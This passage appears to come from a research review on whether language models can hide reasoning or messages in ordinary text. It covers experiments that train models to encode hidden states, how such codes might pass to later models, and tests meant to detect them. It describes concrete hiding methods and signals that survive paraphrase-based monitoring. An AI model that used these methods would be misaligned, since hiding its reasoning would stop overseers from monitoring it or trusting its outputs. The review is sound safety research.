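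That is better than the 50% expected from guessing, but a model that recorded the first two states correctly and guessed the other three would score 70%. The accuracy at each position closely fits this pattern. The first state was right, and from the third onwards the model did little better than chance. Schulz and colleagues think the model was working out the first states silently and then writing them down, which is only messaging. The need to look innocent doesn't explain the failure, because messaging carried the same penalty for looking suspicious.

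### A cover text full of arbitrary choices

One ordinary request gave a very different result. The model had to decide which items to pack under a weight limit by trying several random combinations and keeping the most valuable one. It doesn't matter which combinations the model tries, so it can use that choice to encode the hidden state.

With this cover text, the same Qwen model's accuracy over nine states rose from chance to 100% in about 20 training steps, or 1,300 rollouts, and its answers looked less suspicious as training went on. GPT-5.5 was the only one of nine frontier models to succeed, using a prompt with eight worked examples. It got the final state of a 24-step computation right 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it answered without writing anything first.

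These choices work well for a code because the model has no strong preference among them and none makes the answer worse. Schulz and colleagues point out that AI agents make many arbitrary choices in their work, such as what to name a variable in a program. But a variable name is less arbitrary than a random packing, because a good name describes what the variable holds.

In the packing run, the model earned reward for every state it recorded correctly. Ordinary training would reward at most the final result, so the researchers repeated the run and rewarded only the final state. The 35-billion-parameter model averaged 54% over 40 steps and learned nothing. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which is more than ten times as large, got the final state right every time by step 30. Its hidden record of the earlier states also became fully accurate, although the training did not reward this record.

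Some arithmetic shows why the starting point matters so much here. Suppose the model carries out each step correctly with probability p, and a mistake carries forward into all later states. After nine steps, the final state is right with probability

½ + ½ × (2p − 1)⁹

If the model gets each step right 70% of the time, its final state is right 50.01% of the time. This rises to 57% when p is 90%, and to 92% when p is 99%. A reward for the final state therefore gives almost no signal until the model does most steps correctly. The larger Qwen model probably started closer to that point. In the prompting test, the accuracy of its hidden states fell to chance at about the twelfth position, while most of the other models fell to chance within the first few.

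Although the larger model succeeded, GPT-5-mini rated its answers 5.2 on average and still around 4 at the end, above the limit of 3 that Schulz and colleagues set for text that passes as innocent. The ratings were falling when the run stopped, so longer training might have brought them under the limit.

### Who supplied the code

In all of these runs, the prompt described the code and told the model to record the states with it. Training therefore only had to make the model better at following an instruction, whereas in Gwern Branwen's story it has to come upon a code by chance. This was true even of the run that rewarded only the final state, because its prompt still told the model to keep a hidden record. The result shows that an outcome reward can perfect a hidden calculation the model has been told to attempt, but Roger and Greenblatt's argument requires a much stronger result.

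Schulz and colleagues then let the 35-billion-parameter model design its own code. A fresh copy of the model received the code's description and tried to read back the states, and the reward depended on how many it recovered. The model reached 98% on encoded reasoning within 100 steps and 99% on messaging within 140. Accuracy on steganographic reasoning stayed between 54% and 59% from step 100 to step 280. Over ten states, a model that gets one or two right and guesses the rest would score 55% to 60%, so the model had made no more progress than with a supplied code.

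This rules out the possibility that the supplied codes happened to suit the model badly. It is still far from spontaneous discovery, because the prompt asked for a code and the reader was given the key.

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, came closer to that. They trained Qwen3-235B on pairs of school mathematics questions, with separate reasoning for each question. One reward penalised anything in the first piece of reasoning that was relevant to the second question. Another penalised the model when the second piece of reasoning took up a large share of the text, which gave it an incentive to do that work elsewhere. The model never hid work on the second question in its reasoning about the first. With the first reward, replacing all of the first piece of reasoning with a single random token did not change how often the second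 answer was right.

The test wasn't demanding, because the model could still work on the second question in the space meant for that question, and school mathematics is easy for a model of this size. A run with one question at a time did produce something like a code. It rewarded the model for reaching the right answer through reasoning that led an untrained model to a wrong one. The trained model learned to use ordinary words as a private signal of which of its conclusions to rely on. This signal carried about one bit of information, and no step-by-step calculation depended on it.

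### Unable to do it, or unable to find it

A model may fail to learn a skill through reinforcement learning either because the skill is beyond it or because it uses the skill too rarely for training to reward. Supervised training distinguishes between these causes. Schulz and colleagues generated answers with the code already applied correctly and trained six models to imitate them, so the models did not have to discover the skill themselves.

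The calculations were the cup game and a running total of nine inputs that resets to zero at three. The table gives the number of training steps each model needed to reach 95% accuracy.

| Model | Running total, messaging | Running total, steganographic reasoning | Cups, messaging | Cups, steganographic reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 10,200 | 700 | Not by 1,400 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 | 500 | 2,300 |
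| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | Not by 10,000 | 800 | 1,900 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 | 300 | 900 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | Not by 21,000 | 1,900 | Not by 19,000 |
| Inkling | 1,000 | Not by 2,000 | Not tried | Not tried |

All the models learned encoded reasoning within 200 steps. Steganographic reasoning succeeded in six of the eleven cases and took 2.4 to 20 times as many steps as messaging.

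Both causes seem to be at work. The Qwen model that stalled on five steps of odd-or-even under reinforcement learning later learned nine steps of a harder sum from examples, so it was capable of learning the skill. But even without the exploration problem, it needed 10,200 training steps of 16 examples each, or about 163,000 examples. Roger and Greenblatt's election code, which had only one hidden step, took 2,000 examples.

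Qwen also learned abruptly. For the first 4,300 steps, it never got all nine states right in a test answer. At around step 9,500 it still did so less than 10% of the time, but it passed 90% within about 900 more steps. Part of the jump comes from requiring all nine states to be right at once, since a model that gets each state right 70% of the time gets all nine right only 4% of the time, while one that gets each right 99% of the time gets all nine right 91% of the time. Still, the run would have counted as a failure if it had been stopped at step 9,000, and some of the failures in the table could also be runs that ended too early. Inkling, by far the largest model at 975 billion parameters, was trained for only 2,000 steps on a task that no other model learned in fewer than 3,000.

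The packing task was easy here as well. The 397-billion-parameter Qwen model had fully learned messaging by step 25 and was 99% accurate at steganographic reasoning by step 50.

### Whether the model reads its own marks

A perfect hidden record doesn't prove that the model used it. The model could work out each state internally and add the marks afterwards, like a pupil who does a sum in their head and then writes out the working.

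Schulz and colleagues tested this by changing one state in the model's text to a wrong one, deleting everything after it, and letting the model continue. A model that relies on its marks should continue from the wrong state, while one that calculates the states internally should return to the correct ones.

In the two successful reinforcement learning runs on the packing task, 84% and 71% of the later states followed the error. On the running total, only 2.5% of Qwen's later states followed an error in the first state, compared with 45% for an error in the fourth and 80% to 95% for errors after that. Qwen could apparently redo three or four steps silently but needed its marks beyond that. The failed runs broke down at about the same place, which supports the view that those models were only writing down what they could work out silently.

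Results from other models were less consistent. When trained on the same running total, Inkling-Small mostly followed the error, while Nemotron-3-Super more often returned to the true states. On the cup game, where silent calculation should be hardest, the most consistent model followed the error in only 52% of later states, and many states matched neither the error nor the true sequence. A corrupted record is also unlike anything the models produced in training, so their response to it may not be typical. Schulz and colleagues describe the evidence that the successful models reason through their marks as good but not conclusive.

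### Four jobs in one pass

Steganographic messaging and encoded reasoning are each easy but hard to combine. Schulz and colleagues suggest that this is because of how much the network has to do in a single pass, the computation that produces one token. In steganographic messaging, it has to write sensible text and encode a value it already has. In encoded reasoning, it has to decode the last state, work out the next one and encode that, with no other text to write. In steganographic reasoning, it has to decode, calculate, encode and write sensible text all at once.

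The packing task fits this explanation, because a choice that can't be wrong leaves the network free to deal with the code. But unlike the other tasks, it is also repetitive, and its marks are a whole line apart, so the network has many tokens to prepare the next one. Spacing can't be the whole explanation, since frontier models also failed when the researchers prompted them to reason in codes with one mark per sentence. A direct test would keep the code and the calculation fixed and vary only how hard the ordinary text is to write. Schulz and colleagues say they did not design their experiments to test the hypothesis.

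*NEST* (2026) reached a similar conclusion by prompting 34 models, from older generations to the frontier. The best models did well at hiding a known sequence of numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced sequences of eight single digits perfectly, and got 92% of the numbers right in sequences of four-digit numbers. But when models had to reason through the hidden text, they did worse than with meaningless filler in its place, for every combination of model and type of task. The paper concludes that the text has enough room for the message, and that models are limited by having to reason and encode at the same time.

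*StegoBench* provides similar evidence from messaging. It trained models on examples of 18 published codes. Codes that only required choosing one word at a time worked best, and the two best had bit error rates between 0.2% and 3.2%. Codes that required control over the structure of a passage were far less reliable. Small and mid-sized models often did as well as larger ones on the learnable codes, so size seems to matter less for messaging than it did for the packing task.

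There is also some indirect evidence that tasks compete inside a network. In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) gave five small open models a second task alongside the main question. Counting keywords lowered accuracy on mathematics problems from 88.3% to 82.2%. Remembering three words did not affect accuracy on mathematics problems but lowered it by 6.5 points on analogy puzzles. These losses are small compared with the collapse in steganographic reasoning, and some of them might be due to the longer, more confusing prompt.

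### A disputed sign of hidden reasoning

*Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (Zolkowski, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, 2025) provided the best evidence before Schulz and colleagues that a prompted model could reason steganographically. GPT-4.5 had to track an object's orientation through 3 to 12 moves while answering an unrelated question. It was right 72.1% of the time with no code, and 75.6% and 75.5% of the time when told to hide its reasoning with one of two subtle codes. Schulz and colleagues summarise this result and dispute its interpretation.

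The objection is that the two prompts differed in more than the code. The instructions for using the codes also restated parts of the hidden task, but the prompt without a code did not. Schulz and colleagues added a fairer baseline, which restated the task but asked for no code. They used seven models of similar ability because OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5 by then.

The restatement alone raised accuracy by 3.6 to 8.3 percentage points in six of the seven models. Against the fairer baseline, one of the codes helped no model. The other helped two, Qwen3-235B by 5.3 points and GPT-5-nano by 3.7 in a larger follow-up. In four other models, trying to use a code lowered accuracy by 5.5 to 9.8 points.

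The two remaining gains were real but had little to do with a code. The states hidden in the text were right no more often than chance, and answers with more accurate hidden states were no more likely to be correct. Having more room to write didn't explain the gain either. On sequences of twelve moves, Qwen was right 58.3% of the time with the instructions for the code, 49.9% with the fairer baseline, and 48.6% when it wrote a full ordinary answer first. Schulz and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that the instructions made the models go through the moves one by one as they wrote.

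This means that a gain of three or four points is poor evidence of hidden reasoning unless someone also shows that the text contains the right states. It cannot settle what GPT-4.5 was doing, especially since the new version used a slightly different task.

### Room for stronger models

Schulz and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound on what models can currently learn, because they told the models what to do, chose simple calculations and, in most runs, rewarded every step. The problem would be much harder for a model that had to invent the whole scheme during ordinary training, for a calculation worth hiding.

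They also give two reasons why the bound could be too low. The first is that somebody may yet find a code that is as easy as the packing choices and works in any text, though they consider this unlikely because the model that designed its own code didn't find one. The second, stronger reason is that they had the resources to use reinforcement learning only on small and mid-sized models, and tested frontier models only by prompting, the weakest method. Within a given test, the more capable model was the one that succeeded. GPT-5.5 was the only one of nine models to succeed on the packing task, and the larger Qwen succeeded where the smaller one stayed at chance. Their longest reinforcement learning run, at 49,000 rollouts, was also short. A run of 1,000 steps with 8,192 rollouts each would be about 170 times as long.

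If the single-pass hypothesis is right, the skill should become easier as networks can do more in one pass, and there are signs that this capacity is already useful. Baherwani and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 multiply four-digit numbers without writing any working, and told it to withhold any odd answer. It withheld 33.5% of them. When a count from 1 to 100 came before every answer, the figure rose to 44.5%, and Claude multiplied as accurately as before. The count was identical for every problem, so it could not carry a message; Claude was doing extra work inside the network while it processed the count. The count produced no significant gain in two harder conditions.

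A network that can do more in one pass has more room to decode, calculate, encode and write at the same time, which makes steganography easier. But it can also finish longer calculations without writing anything down, which makes a hidden record less useful.

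## Whether a code would pass to later models

Gwern Branwen argued in 2023 that once one model's outputs carry a useful code, models trained on those outputs will learn it, including models at other companies. A single discovery could then make a code common, even if the code is very unlikely to arise in any one training run.

For a code to pass to a later model, coded text has to get into that model's training data. The code has to help the model predict the text, since pretraining rewards prediction. Reinforcement learning then has to strengthen what the model has learned.

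Text written by one model can easily end up in the training data of later models. People post chatbots' answers online, where developers collect them. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) points out that language models now also write and filter training data for other models.

In Branwen's "42 × 42" example, "a" in a bland preamble goes with the lower of two candidate answers. If a later model can't do the sum, learning the code reduces its uncertainty about the next number by one bit. A stronger model could work out the right answer without the code, but Branwen noted that the code would still help it predict the earlier model's mistakes. Roger and Greenblatt's election experiment shows that a model can learn such a code from text, but all the training examples used the code, which would not be true of web text.

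Reading the code is probably easier to learn than writing it. The word and the answer both appear in the text, so a model can learn the link between them from the text. To write the code, the model must also work out the right answer before it chooses the word.

Even a partial code would help with the third step. In the two-state model, detecting a benefit takes 1/(4b²) rollouts, where b is the reader's bias. If the reader inherits a bias of 0.4 instead of starting with 0.01 by chance, the number falls from 2,500 to about two. Reinforcement learning need not then make the code permanent, though Branwen thought it was bound to. The later model also inherits plain English, which it reads even more reliably, and the reward still has to favour hiding.

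### Preferences carried by numbers

Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues showed that a model can pick up a trait from text that seems unrelated to that trait. They posted their results in 2025 and published them in *Nature* in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, for example, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything else. They then train a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the remaining lists and ask it to name its favourite animal.

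When the teacher model favored owls, student models trained on its numbers named owls over 60% of the time, compared with about 12% without that training, according to Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*. In other versions of the experiment, the researchers replaced the numbers with program code or simple mathematics. Nature Asia reports that the researchers' caveats include the simplicity of the traits and uncertainty about how they pass between models.

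Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about models that start from the same weights. As Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise it, training on the teacher's outputs moves such a student in a direction aligned with the teacher, under suitable conditions. A simplified version shows why. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small change d. On any input, their outputs then differ by about Jd, where the matrix J records how far each output moves when each weight changes. One small training step of size η, taken to reduce the squared difference, changes the student's weights by

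s = η Jᵀ(Jd)

The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

d · s = η |Jd|²

This overlap can't be negative, and it is positive whenever the trait affects the output. The input can therefore be about anything, including numbers. If the student starts from different weights, it has a different J, and the overlap need not be positive. The theorem is only a guide to the experiments, because they use many training steps, sampled numbers and, often, a teacher changed by a prompt instead of by training.

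This is transmission without a message. The prompt about owls slightly shifts all of the teacher's probabilities, including those for numbers, and the student absorbs the shift without decoding anything. In one test, Tang, Anand and Paulo replaced every number in the lists with an independent random draw, keeping only how often the teacher began a list with each number. No single list can contain a message after that. Yet 40% to 92% of the effect remained in Pythia, a family of small open models, and 5% to 36% in another family, OLMo. (In larger chat models, earlier researchers found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect, so there the order seems to matter more.)

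Tang, Anand and Paulo also tested how much the teacher and student need to have in common. They compared each student's preference with that of control students trained on numbers from a teacher without the trait. "Starting weights" in the table are the random weights from which pretraining began.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
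| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes (Pythia) | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Cloud and colleagues had found no transfer between models with different starting weights. These results show that it can happen, but it is usually much weaker than between models with the same starting weights. The strongest cases among the Pythia models also tended to follow long training that damaged the student's general ability. The top row applies to a new model built on the same pretrained weights as its predecessor, and the lower rows apply to a competitor's model or a new generation pretrained from scratch.

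Even between identical models, the effect is easily lost. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model that preferred wolves, with Qwen's standard instructions at the start of each prompt. The trained model named wolves 50.4% of the time when those instructions were present during testing and 12.9% when they were absent, compared with 8.9% before training. They called the effect an artifact of LoRA, a training method that restricts how the weights can change. Feng and colleagues dispute this because a student trained without any restriction also acquired its teacher's preference for cats when it had far more data. With about 25,800 number lists, that student named cats only 3% of the time, while one under the tightest restriction named them 87% of the time.

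These experiments support Branwen's general point that filtering out everything a reader would notice doesn't make one model's text safe for training another. They are weaker evidence about codes, because a favourite animal is a tendency that the teacher and student share, while a code is a rule connecting words to facts. But if the link between "a" and the lower answer is in the text itself, a student can learn it whatever weights it started from.

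### Models trained on watermarked text

Watermarks provide a more direct test because they are hidden patterns in the text itself. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains the method that the company announced in August 2026 to comply with European law. When several words would do equally well, such as "overcast" and "grey", the choice between them is normally random. With the watermark, it depends on a secret key and the few preceding words. The text reads the same, but someone with the key can check whether the word choices match it.

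*On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) found that models can learn to write watermarked text themselves, though they need many samples if the watermark barely distorts the text. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) showed that training on watermarked text leaves a detectable trace in the model, even if nobody intends it.

*TextSeal* (2026) tested three watermarks, including SynthID, the basis for Claude's watermark. A teacher model with 14 billion parameters wrote watermarked chains of thought, and a student model with 3 billion trained on about 2,000 to 2,400 of them. All three watermarks left clear traces in the student's predictions.

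In *Watermark Basins*, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) trained 1,200 student models of 24 designs on watermarked mathematics from one teacher model, then looked for traces of the watermark in text the students wrote later. At a threshold that wrongly flags one clean model in a thousand, their detector caught 79% of the students when the watermark's choices depended on one preceding token and 45% when they depended on three. The best earlier method caught 29% and 1.3%. Most of the students the new detector missed had also failed to learn the mathematics. Many of the 1,200 students were unrelated to the teacher, so different starting weights don't prevent a model from learning a pattern that is in the text.

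Traits and watermarks also respond differently to the same training setting. Loosening LoRA's restriction on weight updates weakened the transfer of animal preferences in Feng and colleagues' experiments, but it raised detection of the watermark from 16% to 100% in Chang and colleagues' experiments. This is probably because a preference is one simple change to a model, while a watermark consists of many small, unrelated changes. An arbitrary code with many entries probably resembles the watermark.

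Branwen worried that watermarks would give models a code to build on. A commenter replied that a watermark like this only swaps one source of random numbers for another, and that training won't teach a model to break cryptography. Both were partly right. Students do absorb traces of the pattern, probably as slight preferences for certain words after certain others, but none of these tests shows a student working out the key. The watermark's choices also depend on the key and the preceding words, not on the problem, so they can't carry information to a later step, such as whether a subtotal is even, and reward has nothing in the pattern to strengthen.

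Chang and colleagues' results fit this. They could still detect the watermark in every student, at a looser threshold, after further reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, but that training had barely moved the weights in the direction associated with the watermark. Training would be more likely to strengthen a useful code, which these experiments don't test.

### What would stop the spread

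Diluting coded text with other text is the most obvious obstacle. Chang and colleagues' detector did no better than chance when at most 10% of the training texts carried the harder, three-token watermark, but it identified over 90% of student models when 75% of the texts did. The share of watermarked text needed for detection depends on the watermark and the test. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports strong evidence of a watermark when only 5% of the training text carried one.

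The two-state model gives a rough estimate of how much dilution weakens a code. Suppose a fraction f of similar-looking texts use "a" for the lower answer and "an" for the higher, and in the rest the choice of word is unrelated to the answer. A model that predicts this mixture perfectly has a reading bias of f/2, so reinforcement learning needs about 1/f² rollouts to detect a benefit.

| Share of similar texts with the code | Bits saved per answer in pretraining | Rollouts needed later |
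|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.007 | 100 |
| 1% | 0.00007 | 10,000 |

Ten thousand rollouts is not many for a large training run. The small savings in the middle column are the bigger obstacle, because pretraining puts little pressure on a model to learn a pattern that saves less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. Below a share of about 2%, the inherited bias would be no larger than the chance bias of 0.01 in the earlier example.

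Branwen replied to the dilution objection that a model's outputs form a recognisable niche, with their own dates, topics and stock phrases. If the later model can tell which texts came from the model that used the code, it can learn the code for those texts alone, and f is close to 100% among them. The later model might then use the code only when imitating that style, much as the wolf preference depended on Qwen's standard instructions.

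Codes from different models could also cancel out. Many codes work equally well, so another company's model might use "a" for the higher answer. Equal amounts of both kinds of text would leave a reader with no bias, unless the reader could tell the two apart.

Rewriting the training text removes a code that depends on exact words. Anthropic expects some of its watermark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite. A signal in meaning or tone is more durable. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that a preference could still pass to a student after another model had paraphrased every training example. The examples were ordinary answers instead of numbers, and Feng and colleagues report that such data keeps subtle traces of the preference that people can often spot. The gloomy tone in Farquhar and colleagues' loan summaries might survive a paraphrase for the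 same reason.

Some codes might depend on features peculiar to one network. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes the weak transfer of traits between models to parts of the signal specific to the model that produced it. If a code used the link that Zur and colleagues found between owls and 087 in Qwen, a different model would start without that link. It could still learn the code from text that later stated the hidden fact. If the marks recorded intermediate steps that the text never stated, the later model could learn only from the final answer.

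Later training can also make a pattern fade from a model's writing. When Chang and colleagues continued to train their students on clean reasoning text, their detector caught only 1% of those with the easiest watermark, the same rate at which it wrongly flags clean models. A test with access to the weights and the original training texts still caught 82%. A trace therefore remained in the students, but the next model would learn only from their writing.

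A code might pass to a later model through the scores used in reinforcement learning, even if the training data contained no text from other models. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Radioactive Feedback*, had one model score the answers of another, the student, during reinforcement learning, adding or subtracting 5% of the maximum score according to features such as the style of quotation marks. The student wrote every answer itself and saw only the scores. It used a favoured feature up to 64.9 percentage points more often than a student whose scores had not been adjusted. The researchers chose these features deliberately and all of them were visible, so they were not a code, but a code might pass between models in the same way.

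### A habit that spread

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit that began with a reward and turned up in a later model's training data. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. OpenAI traced much of this to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The habit also grew in answers written without that personality. OpenAI found many examples containing the two words in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, and GPT-5.5 used them more than GPT-5.4 had.

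This is the loop Branwen described, in which reward makes a pattern common, the model's outputs become training data, and the next model starts with the pattern already in place. But OpenAI doesn't separate the effect of the inherited examples from that of rewards during GPT-5.5's own training, which began before anyone had found the cause of the goblin metaphors. The metaphors also concealed nothing. Employees and users noticed the word "goblin" because it was odd, but they might not have noticed a shift between "so" and "thus".

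None of these cases involves a hidden code that arose by itself and then passed to another model. Researchers supplied the favourite animals and the watermarks, and the goblins were a visible habit. There is also no known case of steganographic reasoning in a production model that a successor could have inherited. Researchers could test Branwen's claim using the code that training produced in the loan experiment. They could mix the experiment's summaries and decisions into another model's training data, then measure whether that model learns to signal nationality in fewer rollouts than one trained on clean summaries.

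## Whether models in use hide messages

Nobody has yet reported a production model that developed a hidden code by itself. This is reassuring only if the available tests would find one. The most common test changes the wording of a model's text, which should break a code that depends on exact wording.

### Rewording the reasoning

Researchers have a second model paraphrase the first model's chain of thought, and the first model then has to answer from the paraphrase. If the first model had used "so" for an even subtotal and "thus" for an odd one, the paraphrase would scramble the two, and accuracy should fall on problems where the model depended on this code.

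Lanham and colleagues ran an early version of this test in 2023, on a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They reworded only the beginning of each chain of thought and let the model write the rest, because the last steps almost always state the answer, and rewording would not remove it. The model that did the rewording never saw the question, which made it less likely to add help of its own. On almost every set, accuracy stayed close to its original level no matter how much of the reasoning they reworded.

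This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Reasoning raised accuracy by 15 percentage points on algebra problems, but by less than 5 on six of the other problem sets, and it lowered accuracy on the remaining one. A code hidden in the reasoning can't help much where the reasoning itself hardly helps, so the test had little to detect. The chains of thought also averaged only four sentences, and the developers had trained the model to be a helpful assistant, not to reason at length for an outcome reward.

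### The test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet

In *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, Roger (2025) tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which does reason at length. Rewording each paragraph as the model writes it, the obvious way to check for hidden messages, can distract the model. In an exploratory trial without any rewording, asking Claude to divide its thoughts into marked blocks lowered its accuracy by 7%.

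Roger therefore collected 10,000 correct chains of thought on mathematics problems from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reword them. He then trained one copy of Claude 3.7's base model on the originals and another on the reworded versions. If the originals contained a code that helped the model reason, the second copy would not learn it and should do worse than the first.

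On 1,500 questions from MATH, a set of competition problems, the two copies scored almost the same. Roger thought the rewording must have broken at least 20% of any links between wording and later steps, so the full benefit of a code could be at most five times the measured difference. This gave a rough upper limit of about 7 percentage points, which implies a measured difference of about 1.4 points. Reasoning as a whole raised scores by more than 50 points. Models trained to answer without reasoning did poorly, and so did one trained to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering.

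By the same arithmetic, a 5-point difference would allow a code worth up to 25 points, about half the benefit of reasoning. Roger wrote that such a result on a future model would make him very concerned. He also called the argument a sketch, because a small amount of visible reasoning might account for most of the 50 points.

One objection is that the two copies' scores may have matched only because 10,000 examples were too few to teach either copy a code. Roger replied that the copy trained on the originals did nearly as well as the model that wrote them, so it can't have missed much that mattered. Another objection is that Claude 3.5 might have recognised its successor's code and preserved it while rewording, which Roger thought very unlikely.

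The study suggests that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's mathematical ability probably did not depend much on a code in its phrasing. Roger took this as evidence against the view that, because English is so inefficient, even mild pressure on length would produce a lot of hidden reasoning. However, his test gave the chains of thought a generous length limit, and he agreed that shorter ones would be worth testing.

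According to Anwar and colleagues, Anthropic later used the same method on Claude Opus 4.6, and as of April 2026 it was the only frontier company to have publicly reported a test for encoded reasoning. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses rewording as the basis for "paraphrasability", a general measure that takes little compute, and tests it on models deliberately trained to have the faults it is meant to detect. These models provide the positive control that Gwern Branwen had said was missing from the early experiments.

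### Signals that survive rewording

Anwar and colleagues tested whether rewording removes a code. They trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters to convey one bit in its summaries of loan applications, the task Farquhar and colleagues had used. They planted six signals: two in the formatting, two in the wording or grammar, and two in the meaning. Before any rewording, the model used each signal to make the right decision every time. A model that ignored the signal and judged only the applicant's finances could be right about 70% of the time.

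They then tried two sets of rewording instructions, a gentle one adapted from Roger's and a more aggressive one. The table shows how often the model's decisions were right after the rewording.

| Where the signal was | Gentle rewording | Aggressive rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 96–100% | 61–74% |
| Wording or grammar | 50–84% | 38–52% |
| Meaning | 100% | 95–100% |

The gentle version fully removed only one of the six signals. The aggressive version did more, but it damaged the content of about 16% of the summaries the researchers checked. For instance, it replaced exact figures with vague descriptions and turned one applicant's annual expenses into monthly ones. Rewording also can't remove a signal that is part of a summary's meaning without changing that meaning.

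Either result of the test therefore has two possible explanations. If accuracy stays the same, there may have been no code, or the code may have survived the rewording. If accuracy falls, the rewording may have destroyed a code or just damaged the reasoning. Anwar and colleagues conclude that the method is a poor way to look for encoded reasoning.

That seems too harsh on Roger's study. The planted signals were simple and consistent, whereas a code that emerged from training would probably be messier and easier to disrupt. A loan summary also leaves more room for slanted interpretation than a mathematics solution does, as Anwar and colleagues acknowledge. Still, their experiment shows that a rewording test can fail, which is a good reason to treat Roger's 20% as a guess.

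Rewording also can't detect information that a model simply leaves out, as in Google's accidental-penalty run.

### Strange and unreadable reasoning

Some models trained with reinforcement learning write reasoning that looks odd. Anwar and colleagues quote a passage from OpenAI's o3 that is worded so unusually that they can't tell whether it is harmless or an attempt at encoded reasoning. Roger mentions models that switch languages partway through a problem.

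Strange wording is poor evidence of steganography, because steganographic text is supposed to look ordinary. It could at most be encoded reasoning, and only if later steps use information that the words carry.

Anwar and colleagues warn that odd text may also be a harmless by-product of training. For example, a model can get into the habit of using a phrase that contributed nothing if the phrase happened to appear in enough successful rollouts.

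Odd text may help a model without carrying information, because every extra token gives the network another pass of computation. Lanham and colleagues found no benefit from replacing the reasoning with dots, and counting didn't help in Roger's study. But Claude Opus 4.5 later multiplied better after a count that was the same for every problem. A model might come to rely on meaningless words in the same way.

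Researchers can test whether strange passages matter by removing them. Arun Jose found in 2025 that accuracy fell sharply when models had to rely on only the legible parts of their reasoning, which suggests that they used the illegible text. However, when models attempted the same question repeatedly, the less legible attempts were neither more nor less accurate, so there was no sign that writing illegibly was an advantage.

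Removing text can also lower accuracy when the text contains no hidden code. Roger deleted words at random from chains of thought before training a model on them. Deleting 5% lowered accuracy slightly and deleting 20% lowered it a lot, and the effect did not differ significantly between original and reworded text. A fairer test would swap each strange passage for an equally strange one from a different problem. If accuracy did not fall, the original passage was not carrying information specific to the problem.

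### Comparing two readers

In February 2026, Anwar and colleagues proposed a way to measure hidden information without knowing the code used to hide it or having a sample of text without hidden messages. They reasoned that a hidden message is useful only if it improves what its reader does, so they compare how much the same text helps two readers. The "receiver" may know the code. When a model reads its own reasoning, it is the receiver. The "sentinel" is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code. Both must answer immediately, without reasoning first.

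Let X be the problem, Z the text, Y the correct answer, and u(Y, c) the score for giving the response c, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let V be the set of methods d that a reader is able to use to turn what it sees into a response. The reader's best average scores without and with the text are

U(Y | X) = max over d in V of E[u(Y, d(X))]

U(Y | X, Z) = max over d in V of E[u(Y, d(X, Z))]

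where E is the average over problems and texts. The usable information in the text is the improvement:

I = U(Y | X, Z) − U(Y | X)

The "steganographic gap" is the difference between the two readers' improvements, and dividing it by the receiver's improvement gives a normalised version:

gap = I(receiver) − I(sentinel)

normalised gap = 1 − I(sentinel) / I(receiver)

Suppose the two readers have to say whether a total is even or odd, and neither can do so without the text.

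| | Receiver | Sentinel |
|---|---|---|
| Right without the text | 50% | 50% |
| Right with the text | 90% | 60% |
| Improvement | 40 points | 10 points |

The gap is 30 points and the normalised gap is 0.75, so three-quarters of what the receiver gains from the text is unavailable to the sentinel. If the total had appeared openly in the text, both would have reached 90% and the gap would be zero.

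This measure depends on how useful the code is, whereas Cachin's definition depends on how much a coded text differs from ordinary text. A single hidden bit produces a large gap if it settles the answer, but there is no gap if nobody uses the hidden bits, even if there are a thousand of them. The text also doesn't have to look innocent, so the measure covers encoded reasoning as well as steganography.

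Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on codes they had set up themselves. In one experiment, they trained three versions of a model on the coin-flip task. The first learned no code, the second learned two codewords, and the third learned those two plus two more. When the first model read the third model's reasoning, the normalised gap was 0.92. The gap fell to 0.29 when the second model, which had learned half the codewords, read it, and to about zero when the third model read its own reasoning. In another experiment, the gap shrank when the sentinel had more time to reason, because it began to work out the code.

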